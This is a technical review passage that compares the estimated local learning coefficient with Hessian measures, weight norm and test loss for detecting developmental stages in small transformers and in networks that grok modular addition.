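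Agreement between the LLC and the Hessian measures doesn't show that the LLC adds anything, because we would expect them to agree if both summarised the same curvature, as they do near a minimum with a quadratic loss. Evidence that the LLC adds something has to come from cases where the measures disagree and an independent marker supports the LLC. The best example in this run is head 1:6, which the prefix-matching score identifies as an induction head and the LLC groups correctly. The boundary at step 6,500 is a weaker example because the LLC does not find it in every run.

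### Later runs and larger models

Wang and colleagues repeated the LLC analysis on their three extra runs but did not compute the Hessian trace for them. They assigned the heads in the new runs to the groups that one clustering algorithm had found in the original run. With two groups in the second layer, this picked out exactly the induction heads in all three runs, whether a run had one or two. In the first layer, it separated the previous-token and current-token heads from the multigram heads in two of the three runs.

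They also tested Pythia-70M, a model with about 70 million weights, by measuring the relative difference between each head's LLC on code and on ordinary text. This measure singled out the model's one previous-token head. It also split the heads of a later layer into two groups, which matched the prefix-matching scores for all but one head. They again did not include a Hessian baseline.

Two follow-up studies from 2025 used a related measure on the same small language model. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced susceptibilities, which describe how a head's contribution to the loss responds to a small change in the data. The sampler perturbs the weights, and the susceptibility measures whether the loss on a given token tends to change together with the loss from perturbing the head. This gives a table with one number for each pair of token and head. Baker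 and colleagues then looked for the main patterns of variation in the table.

The largest pattern was almost the same for all heads and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next had positive weights on the five heads of the induction circuit (0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7) and negative weights on the other eleven. This separation appeared in all four training runs. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so it is easier to recognise if one already knows which heads to expect. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between susceptibilities and ablation effects for individual tokens, which suggests that the sampler provides information that ablation does not.

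*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) followed the same measure through training. Tokens that complete a repeated pattern gradually separated from other tokens as the induction circuit formed, and three additional runs gave similar results. The method works on patterns in the data as well as on heads, but the study comes from an overlapping team and uses the same kind of model.

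These results make it more likely that sampling-based measures can locate induction heads reliably. It is still unclear whether the Hessian trace would do as well, since that comparison still seems to rest on a single training run. Both methods also take considerable compute on larger models, because each head needs its own estimate. According to Baker and colleagues, computing susceptibilities for all 384 heads of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters costs about $5,000 for one checkpoint, so a full curve over training would cost many times that.

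## In a transformer that learns regression in context, which measure follows the known changes?

In the two-layer language model, the Hessian trace and the LLC mostly rose together. Hoogland and colleagues also compared the measures in a much smaller transformer, with about 50,000 weights, that learns to infer a linear rule from examples. For long stretches of its training, the estimated LLC moved in the opposite direction from the curvature or the weight norm.

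### The task and the known changes

Each sequence contains up to eight examples of a hidden rule, which is a list of four random numbers, $t$. Each example pairs a random input $x$, also four numbers, with the answer $y$, which is $t\cdot x$ plus noise of variance 0.125. Every sequence has a new rule, so the network has to work it out from the examples.

The best possible method is known. Suppose the rule were a single number and the examples were $x=1, y=3.1$ and $x=2, y=5.8$. The best estimate of the rule is

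$$\hat t = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + 0.125} = \frac{14.7}{5.125} \approx 2.87,$$

so the network should answer about −2.87 when $x=-1$. This method is called ridge regression. It is ordinary line-fitting with a slight pull towards zero, the average rule. Before it has seen any examples, the network should simply answer zero.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares larger transformers with ridge regression. When the rules came from a fixed list of intermediate length, the networks first came to resemble ridge regression and later specialised in the listed rules. The 50,000-weight network has no list to memorise, but late in training it specialises in a different way.

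Hoogland and colleagues tracked the transformer's behaviour and weights for 500,000 steps, using measures that don't depend on the LLC. The transformer first learned to ignore the examples and answer close to zero, and its average squared answer reached a minimum of about 0.1 just after step 1,000. It then learned to use the examples, starting with the first few, and for a while its answers late in the sequence got worse. From about step 23,000, its ability to refine its estimate between the fourth and eighth examples stopped improving, though it kept getting better at using the first four.

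The later changes are less obvious. Between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, the network got worse on inputs with more than about three times the usual variance, but kept improving on ordinary inputs and on unusually large rules. In the same period, many of its layer-normalisation weights fell to zero. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's inputs and then multiplies each one by a learned weight, so a weight of zero removes that input. The collapse to zero was strongest just before the unembedding, the final step that produces the answer, and later spread to earlier layers.

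The LLC curve divides the run into five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What changes, according to other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns to answer close to zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Weights collapse before the unembedding; large inputs cause more errors |
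| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Little further change |

The fall in LR3 and LR4 cancels a third of the earlier rise and is much larger than the language model's 3% dip. Repeated estimates at the same checkpoint had an average standard deviation of 4.2, so the fall is also large compared with the noise, but the final rise of 3.56 is too small to tell apart from it. All five training runs, which started from different random weights, went through the same five stages.

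### The loss and the weight norm

The loss curve clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, but not the other two. For each doubling of the number of training steps, the loss fell by 0.42 in LR2, which ended at step 40,000, and then by 0.042, 0.037 and 0.045 in the last three stages. Over those three stages the loss fell at nearly the same rate, while the LLC fell, then fell faster, and then leveled off.

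The weight norm rises during LR3 and LR4, while the LLC falls. This is the clearest evidence in this network that the two measure different things. Hoogland and colleagues trained the network without weight decay, which would have pulled the weights towards zero, so a simpler solution did not need to have a smaller weight norm.

The norm could still be a good detector even though it moves in the opposite direction to the LLC, because a curve that bent upwards whenever the weights started to collapse would date the collapse as well as one that bent downwards. Hoogland and colleagues plot the norm and its slope but don't say whether the slope changes at the stage boundaries. Their result therefore shows that the norm can't substitute for the LLC, but not whether it could date the stages.

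### The Hessian trace and the largest eigenvalue

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace and the largest eigenvalues on a batch of 1,024 sequences, using the open-source library PyHessian. Both measures rose with the LLC in the first part of LR2. From about step 20,000, they fell while the LLC was still rising. All three fell early in LR3. At about step 120,000, the trace and the largest eigenvalues began to rise while the LLC continued to fall.

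Hoogland and colleagues report that the Hessian measures show only one of the four stage boundaries. They don't say which one, but the measures have a turning point at step 120,000, close to the boundary at 126,000. In the first version of the paper, they described the same turning points but counted two boundaries. The count depends on how close a turning point must be to a boundary, which they judged by eye.

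Cancellation by negative eigenvalues may explain some of the fall in the trace at step 20,000. But the largest eigenvalue also fell, and cancellation cannot affect it, so at least some of the flattening was real.

The two methods also used very different amounts of data. For each checkpoint, the LLC sampler ran ten chains and kept 4,000 draws from each, with a batch of 1,024 sequences per draw. A single batch may give a noisier curve, which could hide small features, but noise is less likely to explain a long rise or fall in the wrong direction.

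### Why collapsing weights can lower only the LLC

The network multiplies a normalised number $z$ by a learned weight $s$, and the next layer multiplies the result by its weights $W_1, \dots, W_{64}$ to contribute to 64 outputs. The outputs depend on $s$ and the $W_j$ only through the 64 products $W_j s$. If the data constrain all 64 products, they contribute 64 × 1/2 = 32 to the LLC.

If $s$ falls to zero and the task does not need $z$, the weights $W_j$ can take any value without changing the outputs. Only $s$ still matters, because moving it away from zero would let $z$ affect the outputs again. The contribution to the LLC is then 1/2, a fall of 31.5. Hoogland and colleagues put the fall at 32, half the number of freed weights, because their count leaves out the remaining constraint on $s$.

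The difference matters for the unembedding, where the network reads out only one number. The single product, $Ws$, contributes 1/2 both before and after the collapse, so the collapse has no direct effect on the LLC. It can still lower the LLC indirectly, because earlier weights that write to the ignored numbers also lose most of their influence. By this argument, the LLC should fall further when the collapse reaches layers that feed many outputs. The estimates fit this pattern, falling by 12.3 in LR3, when the collapse was mostly at the unembedding, and by 44.1 in LR4, when it reached the normalisation before the first attention layer.

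This explanation is plausible but untested. The calculation requires weights of exactly zero, but in several middle layers the weights became small without getting very close to zero. Hoogland and colleagues write that establishing a link between the collapse and the LLC is beyond the scope of their paper.

The collapse has little effect on the weight norm. When $s$ falls from 1 to 0, the squared norm falls by 1, but the 64 freed weights keep their values because there is no weight decay to shrink them. Meanwhile, the biases, constants that layer normalisation adds after multiplying, spread over a much wider range. This adds to the norm and may account for part of its rise.

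The largest Hessian eigenvalues may also not reveal the collapse, because the directions that become flat need not have been steep. With the sampler settings used here, a direction with a curvature of 0.2 contributes half of its maximum to the estimated LLC. Suppose that 106 directions with a curvature of 1 become flat while the curvature of the steepest direction rises from 1,000 to 1,106. By the quadratic formula, the estimated LLC falls by 44, about as much as it does in LR4. The trace does not change, and the largest eigenvalue rises.

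If almost all the curvature came from directions where it is far below 0.2, the estimated LLC would be about 2.5 times the trace, and the two curves would have the same shape. Their shapes differ, so the sampler's estimate depends on something other than total curvature in this network.

### Do the missed boundaries mark real changes?

The LLC defines the four boundaries, so the table compares each boundary with the other measures. It includes turning points in the network's outputs, which Hoogland and colleagues found with the same principal component analysis they used on the language model.

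| Boundary | Independent changes | Loss | Hessian measures | Turn in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Answers are closest to zero just afterwards | Bends | No match reported | 2,500 |
| 40,000 | Collapse has begun; no marker changes sharply at this step | Bends | Turned earlier, at about 20,000 | 34,500 |
| 126,000 | Errors on large inputs stop growing quickly; collapse spreads to earlier layers | No clear feature | Turn at about 120,000 | 106,100 |
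| 320,000 | Collapse ends; errors on large inputs are roughly constant afterwards | No clear feature | No match reported | None |

The first boundary is a real change in behaviour, but detecting it doesn't require the LLC, since it is visible in the loss.

The LLC boundary at step 40,000 is harder to interpret. Learning from the examples adds constrained directions, and the collapse removes them. The LLC reflects the net effect, so it peaks when the collapse begins to remove directions faster than learning adds them, even if neither process changes abruptly at that point. The token embedding, which encodes the inputs, and the attention patterns had started to simplify by about step 23,000, when the network also stopped getting better at refining its estimates. These changes are closer to the turn in the Hessian measures than to the LLC boundary, so the Hessian measures are arguably better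 here for dating the start of the simplification.

Hoogland and colleagues' own analysis supports this reading. When they loosened the rule for boundaries to include steps where the LLC almost levels off, they found four more, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000. The boundary at 23,000 is close to the Hessian turn at 20,000. The stricter rule leaves it out, so the comparison doesn't count the Hessian measures as detecting this change, which the LLC shows only faintly.

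The boundary at step 320,000 is the strongest evidence in favour of the LLC, because the other measures in the table don't show it, and the layer-normalisation weights and the errors on large inputs both confirm that a long process had ended. But the boundary marks the end of a simplification rather than the formation of a circuit. Counting the layer-normalisation weights that are close to zero would also find it with almost no compute, although only someone who already suspected that these weights had collapsed would think to count them. The LLC can be used without that suspicion, but so can the loss and the Hessian, which together show three of the four boundaries.

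*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, calls a stage in which the LLC falls "compression". The term fits LR3 and LR4, where the weights also became simpler by measures that do not use the LLC. However, the network became more fragile on large inputs, so a falling LLC does not mean that the network is becoming more general.

### Would the full spectrum have caught them?

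Hoogland and colleagues attribute the Hessian's failures to its largest eigenvalues, which dominate the trace and, by definition, the top of the spectrum. This is a good reason to distrust those two summaries, but it doesn't rule out other measures based on the Hessian. In the example above, when 106 directions go flat, the number of eigenvalues above 0.2 falls by 106 while the trace stays the same.

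They had the tools to try this. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the library of that name, describes a method for estimating the density of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, as well as its trace and largest eigenvalues. Hoogland and colleagues object that computing a full Hessian becomes impractical as networks grow, but estimating the density doesn't require the full matrix. Even the full matrix would take only about 10 gigabytes for 50,000 weights. This network is small enough for the exact test that Wang and colleagues suggested after their rank estimates failed.

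The test would still require a threshold. Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, studied networks whose weights exactly match those of a target network. With polynomial activation functions, the Hessian rank worked as an effective number of parameters. With a more typical smooth activation function, the Hessian always had full rank, so counting eigenvalues that are exactly zero would find none. The small eigenvalues also determined how learning proceeded over long times, which is another reason to look beyond the steepest directions late in training.

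*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies a simplified model that is closer to the regression task. In this model, the fraction of a matrix's eigenvalues that are zero determines the shape of the loss landscape. The matrix depends only on the training data, so the fraction stays constant throughout training and can't be used to date a change. A transformer's Hessian does change as its weights change, and no result for the simplified model shows how well a count of zero eigenvalues would follow the stages.

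A count would probably fall during the collapse, and it might fall where the exact LLC does not. At the unembedding, many of the layer-normalisation weights went to zero together with the weights they multiply. For one such pair, the loss near zero behaves like $W^2s^2$, which is zero along both axes, so the count falls from one to zero while the LLC stays at 1/2. The count would therefore be more sensitive to that part of the collapse, but a less accurate measure of how far the weights can move without raising the loss much.

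Computing the full spectrum would also help show whether the sampler captures anything the eigenvalues don't. One could put the eigenvalues into the quadratic formula, using the sampler's temperature and localisation, and compare the result with the estimated LLC at each checkpoint. If the two curves agreed, the LLC's advantage over the trace in this network would come from how it weights the eigenvalues, and a spectrum would provide the same information. If they differed near a minimum, that would suggest an effect of quartic and higher terms in the loss, or sampling errors.

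## Does the weight norm tell as much as the learning coefficient when a network groks?

Hoogland and colleagues trained the regression transformer without weight decay, and its weight norm rose while its estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) fell. Networks that learn modular addition are usually trained with weight decay, and there the two curves look alike. The norm takes almost no compute, so if the two curves always looked alike when a network groks, there would be no need to estimate the LLC by sampling for this purpose.

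### Two measures that follow the test loss

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated LLCs for modular addition at a hackathon in October 2023. They trained networks on several values of the modulus $p$, and trained others of the same design on tables of random answers, which a network can only memorise. The LLC of the networks that learned addition grew in proportion to $p$, while the LLC of the memorising networks grew roughly with $p^2$, as one would expect if each stored pair takes up some of the weights. The estimates hardly depended on how many frequencies a network used. At the largest prime, different runs learned between four and seven circuits, and their LLCs agreed to within about 10%.

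The LLC therefore distinguishes the two kinds of network after training. Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated it during training and found that it followed the test loss, although the sampler used only training pairs. These estimates were more sensitive to the sampler's settings because the checkpoints were not at a minimum of the loss. One reader objected that the LLC curve didn't show where generalisation began. The test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but the LLC only climbed faster around that point, and the falling training loss could explain the faster climb.

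Stan van Wingerden, a developer of the DevInterp software for estimating LLCs, later repeated the experiment on a small network. Again the LLC, estimated on training data alone, closely followed the test loss. Singular learning theory partly explains this, because a Bayesian learner with $n$ data points has an expected generalisation error of about $\lambda/n$. But the network is not a Bayesian learner, and the amount of data stays fixed while it trains.

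A reader asked whether "unprincipled" measures, such as the weight norm, would predict the test loss as well. Another reader plotted the norm for a few runs, training on half of all pairs to make grokking faster and more consistent. The norm also followed the test loss. Van Wingerden got a very similar plot and concluded that the LLC and the norm measure "basically the same thing in this setup".

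This is a comparison by eye, over a handful of runs of one task, with no measurement of how closely either curve fits. It removes the reason for preferring the LLC here, since the norm needs no tuning, but it can't show that the two measures are equally good. The reader who ran the first comparison also doubted that the task was a demanding test. Training such a small model involves so few separate events that many measures might capture them.

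### Why the two might agree

Another participant asked whether the LLC drives the weight norm, the norm drives the LLC, or something else drives both. The respondent said that there is no known general reason for a link and that the two enter the free energy in separate terms. Their best guess was that the simpler solution happens to have the smaller norm in this task.

Some of the agreement between the weight norm and the estimated LLC could come from the sampler's settings and not from the exact $\lambda$. With strong localisation, the estimated LLC is close to a multiple of the Hessian trace. In the two-weight network with loss $(ab-1)^2$, that trace is a multiple of the squared weight norm, and larger networks multiply weights together in the same way. Repeating van Wingerden's comparison with weaker localisation would test whether the settings contribute to the agreement.

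The most sceptical reply was that a simple explanation based on regularisation seems enough to account for the training dynamics, so singular learning theory isn't obviously needed. The regularisation explanation predates the LLC estimates.

### Weight decay as the driver

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains grokking by plotting the loss against the weight norm. The training loss is L-shaped, high at small norms and low at all larger ones, while the test loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights fits its training data while its norm is still too high for it to generalise. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until the norm reaches the range where the test loss is low.

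*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) later made this account more exact by recording the weight norm at the step where networks grokked. At a weight decay of 3, the norm was 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1 for learning rates spanning a factor of ten, although the time to grok varied sevenfold. A norm curve can therefore show how close a network is to grokking. But the norm at grokking rose from 49 to 63 when the weight decay fell from 3 to 0.3, and from 42 to 67 when the modulus rose from 29 to 97, so someone with only one run would not know which value to wait for.

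*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) offers an alternative to the weight-decay account. It argues that grokking depends on the effective learning rate, the size of the training steps relative to the size of the weights. Either shrinking the weights or raising the learning rate increases it. Targeted increases in the effective learning rate made networks grok at chosen points in training. On this view, the weight norm falls when networks grok in ordinary runs, but grokking doesn't require that fall.

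*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an example small enough to compare the measures by hand. A model that should learn to add three numbers predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$, and its only training example is $1+1+1=3$. The weights soon reach the plane $w_1+w_2+w_3=3$, where the model fits the example perfectly. Weight decay then moves them along this plane to the point with the smallest norm, which is close to (1, 1, 1). The weights (1, 1, 1) add any three numbers correctly.

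Suppose the network first reaches the weights (3, 0, 0), where it predicts 3 instead of 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. By the time it reaches (1, 1, 1), the test error is zero and the squared norm has fallen from 9 to 3. The training loss, $(w_1+w_2+w_3-3)^2$, constrains only the sum of the weights. Everywhere on the plane where this loss is zero, the LLC $\lambda$ is 1/2, the Hessian rank is 1 and the Hessian trace is 6. So the norm changes during the transition, but the LLC and both Hessian measures stay constant.

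This example favours the regularisation explanation. It also shows that when a model begins to generalise, the LLC falls only if the general solution is more degenerate than the memorised one. Panickssery and Vaintrob's results suggest that this is true of modular addition. In a footnote to *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) mentions a comparison where it was not. On a regression problem with sine waves, a wide network meant to memorise had a lower LLC than a simple model built from the right waves. The two had different architectures, so this is weak evidence about what happens within one network.

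### Grokking while the norm rises

Networks that grok without weight decay are a problem for the weight-norm account, but they are unusual. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied needed a regulariser to grok. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every network that fitted its training pairs with weight decay grokked, and none grokked without it within 15,000 epochs. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) found that grokking on addition modulo 97 needed weight decay within a narrow range.

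In other set-ups, however, networks grok without weight decay while their weight norm rises. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Tanishq Kumar and colleagues showed this in a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi trained a transformer on the output probabilities of another that had already grokked a different modulus. The student also grokked without weight decay as its norm rose. With the same optimiser but no teacher, it didn't grok in 15,000 steps.

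*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) gives the most detailed example. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, starting from weights eight times their usual size. Without weight decay, training accuracy was nearly perfect by 100,000 steps, while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, although the network still classified its training images perfectly. The weight norm increased throughout. With a weight decay of 0.01, the norm fell or levelled off, and test accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

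In this run, the norm rises both when the network starts to generalise and when it stops, so a rising norm does not distinguish the two events. Prakash and Martin also tracked "local circuit complexity", which measures how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are set to zero. This is a different measure from the LLC, despite the similar name, and it did not signal the collapse in advance.

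In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) solve a model that shows how the norm can rise. Each input has one weak feature that always reveals the right class, plus many features of pure noise. The output is $uv$ times the useful feature plus a weighted sum of the noise features. The noise weights quickly fit most of the training labels by chance, and the product $uv$ then grows slowly. Gning and Dohmatob prove that the resulting delay in generalization doesn't require weight decay, and that too much weight decay can prevent the model from reaching a given test accuracy.

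One experiment has 400 examples, 360 noise features and a useful feature of strength 0.01. The squared norm of the noise weights, which do the memorising, is about 9 on the plateau and then falls to zero. But $uv$ has to reach 100, so $u$ and $v$ each grow to about 10 and together add about 200 to the total squared norm, which rises about twentyfold. Someone who knew which weights fitted the noise could still date the transition from the norm of those weights.

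An LLC curve would show little in this model. The loss keeps the same curvature along the 360 noise directions throughout training, and these directions add about 180 to the estimate if the sampler's settings capture their full contribution. Learning the useful feature adds at most 1/2 more.

### An experiment that would separate them

Nobody appears to have published an LLC curve for a network that grokked with no weight decay at all. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* comes close, since its 100-seed run used a weight decay of only 0.00001. The existing cases stand as follows:

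| Case | Test performance | Weight norm | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Wingerden's modular addition | Improves late | Follows the test loss | Follows the test loss |
| Three-weight adder, with weight decay | Improves late | Falls | Constant at 1/2 |
| Two-layer modular arithmetic, no weight decay | Improves late | Rises | No published curve |
| Handwritten digits, no weight decay | Improves late, then collapses | Rises throughout | No published curve |

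If the LLC fell with the test loss in the last two cases, it would reflect something about the solution that the norm does not. This would be the best evidence so far that the LLC adds information about grokking. The run on handwritten digits would test this twice, because an LLC that follows generalisation should fall as the network generalises and rise again during the collapse. If the LLC stayed flat or rose with the norm while test performance improved, its agreement with the test loss in ordinary modular addition would look like an effect of weight decay. If it fell well before the test loss did, it might be tracking the general solution as it formed, which would need checking against an independent marker.

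A fall in the estimated LLC would still need a control, because the estimate can also fall when the network merely becomes more confident in what it has memorised. Many grokking experiments use the cross-entropy loss, whose curvature with respect to the right answer's score is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to that answer. This is about 0.01 at $q=0.99$ and 0.0001 at $q=0.9999$. Without weight decay, little stops the scores from growing, so the loss landscape can flatten and lower the estimate. Prakash and Martin used squared error, which avoids this problem. Their network has only about 200,000 weights, so the experiment would take little compute.

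*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful control for modular addition. It keeps the pairs $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ on the same side of the split between training and test data, and changes nothing else. In all ten runs, the network fitted its training pairs but never generalised. If the weight norm or the LLC fell in those runs as it does in an ordinary run, the fall would not be a sign of generalisation.

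### Held-out loss

Both measures look useful in these experiments because they resemble the test loss, which anyone can compute directly. A modular-addition network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs leaves almost 9,000 for testing, and evaluating them takes one forward pass. A measure that follows the test loss without using test data is theoretically interesting, but the test loss is better for someone who only wants to know when the network generalises. A test loss is usually available for language models too, since there is almost always new text to test them on.

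Holding out data for testing is a disadvantage when data are scarce. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi found that their transformers did not grok without a teacher when trained on 25% of the pairs or fewer, so near that threshold every training pair matters. But a few hundred test pairs are enough to recognise a jump from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy.

The reader who proposed the weight norm also suggested averaging the log-probabilities the network gives to all possible answers, which can be done when the inputs are available but the right answers aren't. If the network's answers on new inputs are no better than random, this average with its sign reversed is the expected test loss. For a network that gives 99% to one of 113 answers and divides the rest equally, the sign-reversed average is about 9.2, compared with 4.7 for uniform guessing. The value is the same whether the network's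 top answer is right or wrong, so the average describes a confident memoriser well but can't show when the network begins to generalise.

Held-out loss is also a poor guide to performance on inputs unlike the held-out ones. An LLC estimated on training data has the same weakness. In the regression transformer, the LLC fell while the network was getting worse on unusually large inputs.

The test loss is least useful for dating the circuit's formation. In Nanda and colleagues' run, a curve that matched the test loss exactly would have missed the 8,000 epochs in which the Fourier circuit formed. To improve on the test loss, the LLC or the weight norm would have to change during those epochs, when the excluded loss was already rising. Van Wingerden's comparison judged both measures against the test loss, so it doesn't show whether either one changes then.

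## Does the Hessian trace follow grokking as closely as the learning coefficient?

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Ben Cullen and colleagues, contains the most direct comparison of the Hessian trace with the LLC during grokking. They estimated both measures at the same checkpoints of a network that groks. The two curves moved together until the network had generalised, then separated.

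### One network, one hundred seeds

The network adds two numbers modulo 53. It has 106 inputs (one for each possible value of each number), 1,024 hidden neurons that square a weighted sum of the inputs, and 53 outputs. Cullen and colleagues trained its 162,816 weights on squared error with a very small weight decay and plotted curves averaged over 100 random seeds.

They estimated the LLC from three chains of 600 draws after 100 burn-in steps, with $n\beta = 30$ and a localisation strength of 5. They estimated the trace using Hutchinson's method with 100 random vectors.

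| Phase | Validation accuracy | Estimated LLC | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Poor, although training accuracy is near its maximum | Reaches a peak | Reaches a peak |
| Generalisation | Rises sharply | Falls | Falls |
| After accuracy saturates | Stays high | Keeps falling, then levels off | Rises |

On this evidence, the trace is as good as the LLC for dating the transition. Neither measure needs validation data, and both peak before validation accuracy rises. The trace also takes less compute, needing about 300 gradients per checkpoint compared with 2,100 for the LLC sampler, by the rough count used for the language model and with batches of the same size.

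Cullen and colleagues judged by eye that the two curves were "closely aligned" and give no correlation or lag. Averaging over seeds could also hide a small lag. If the trace peaked 300 epochs before the LLC in every run, but peak times varied by thousands of epochs between runs, both average peaks would be broad and would look simultaneous. Reporting the lag between the two peaks in each run would settle this.

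They also compared both curves with accuracy and loss, not with a marker of the Fourier circuit, so the experiment doesn't show whether either measure responds when the circuit starts to form. They repeated the LLC curves for other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decays, but reported the trace for only one configuration.

### Why the curves separate

Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps simplifying the network after it has generalised. Fewer directions in weight space then affect the loss, which lowers the LLC, but the loss becomes steeper along those that remain, which raises the trace.

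The quadratic formula for the estimated LLC shows that the Hessian trace can rise while the estimate falls. With their sampler settings, a direction with a curvature of about 0.17 contributes half of its maximum to the estimate. If 1,000 directions with a curvature of 0.1 are replaced by 100 directions with a curvature of 2, the trace doubles from 100 to 200, while the estimated LLC falls from about 188 to 46.

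The earlier agreement may have a less interesting explanation. By the same formula, if most of the curvature came from directions with Hessian eigenvalues well below 0.17, the learning coefficient estimate would be about three times the trace. An estimate of the full Hessian spectrum would test both explanations, but Cullen and colleagues don't report one.

The trace could also have risen because the weights moved along a valley, as in the two-weight network with loss $(ab-1)^2$. The grokking network has such valleys too, since doubling a neuron's input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the outputs unchanged. In the two-weight case, however, weight decay lowers the trace, which slightly favours Cullen and colleagues' explanation.

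Separate evidence suggests that networks keep simplifying after they generalise. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding (the weights that encode the input numbers) in networks trained on modular arithmetic. The rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the network had generalised. In the networks without attention, the rank at the transition was three to five times its final value. Truong did not compare the rank with the LLC, but one would expect a late fall in the LLC if the network were still simplifying.

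The gap between the LLC and the trace may therefore help show when this simplification ends, but it can't be used to detect grokking because it appears after the network has generalised.

### What the exact formulas predict

Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. They also derive exact values of λ for networks of this type. Taken at face value, these values point the other way:

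| Solution | What varies | λ for modulus 53 and width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, with frozen hidden weights | 54,272 output weights | At most 27,136 |
| Generic late solution | All 162,816 weights | 80,896 |

The first formula describes early training, when the output weights fit the data quickly and the hidden weights have barely moved. It treats the hidden neurons' responses as fixed features. If these features can span $l$ dimensions, then

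$$\lambda = \tfrac12\, p \min(l, K),$$

where $p$ is the modulus and $K$ the width. Cullen and colleagues give a range of 2,782.5 to 27,136. The upper end applies here, because squaring the sum of one weight for each input number can produce features that span all 2,809 input pairs. This is more than the 1,024 neurons, so $K$ is the smaller number.

The second formula counts the directions in which each neuron can change the function. A neuron has 106 input weights and 53 output weights, but rescaling one set against the other has no effect, so 158 directions remain. Hence

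$$\lambda = \tfrac12 K(3p-1) = \tfrac12 \times 1{,}024 \times 158 = 80{,}896.$$

The two values are not comparable, because the first leaves out the hidden weights. The sampler varies all the weights, and letting the hidden weights vary can only add constrained directions, so the memorising network's LLC is at least 27,136. The frozen network also can't fit its training data exactly. Under the baseline settings, Cullen and colleagues train on 40% of the pairs, about 1,123 examples, and 1,024 fixed features are too few to match that many arbitrary targets. The hidden weights must therefore have changed by the time the training loss is close to zero.

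The second value is too high for this task. It is 99% of the largest λ any solution could have, which is half the number of weights. But the loss depends on only 53 outputs for each of 2,809 pairs, or 148,877 numbers. The Hessian rank at a perfect solution can't exceed that, so a λ equal to half the rank is at most about 74,400. The limit falls to about 29,800 if we use only the training pairs, as the estimator does. The formula assumes that the inputs are varied enough to reveal every change in the network's quadratic function, but pairs of whole numbers encoded this way are not.

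Cullen and colleagues call 80,896 a generic reference value and say that a trained network may have a lower one. If some neurons are redundant, only the distinct ones contribute to λ, 79 each, so a network with at most 343 distinct neurons out of 1,024 would have a late value below 27,136. Cullen and colleagues do not report the number of distinct neurons, but they find that the final LLC keeps growing with width and conclude that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant neurons. The LLC could also grow with width if a fixed fraction of the neurons were distinct.

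The theory and the estimates agree only in trend. The final estimated LLC rose linearly with both the modulus and the width, as the second formula predicts. Its absolute value is not a useful check on the theory, because the estimate for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's step size and localisation strength. Cullen and colleagues therefore kept these settings fixed and compared only trends.

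The trend is a weak test, however, because other formulas predict it too. The frozen-feature value $\frac12 pK$ and half the number of weights are also linear in the modulus and the width. The formulas differ mainly in their slopes, by a factor of about three, and we can't check the slope with an estimate whose scale is unknown. So the evidence that the LLC falls when the network groks comes from the measured curve, and the formulas don't yet explain the fall.

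### Flat networks that still memorise

Even if the Hessian trace follows grokking closely, a falling trace may not be specific to grokking. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) argue in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation. They found that relative flatness emerged near the onset of generalisation and predicted it, and that training networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation.

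Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, disputes this using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Harwani trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113. With SAM but no weight decay, the networks became much flatter but kept memorising. With SAM and weight decay together, they generalised up to four times sooner, in epochs, than with weight decay alone. So curvature can fall without grokking, at least when the training method seeks flat regions.

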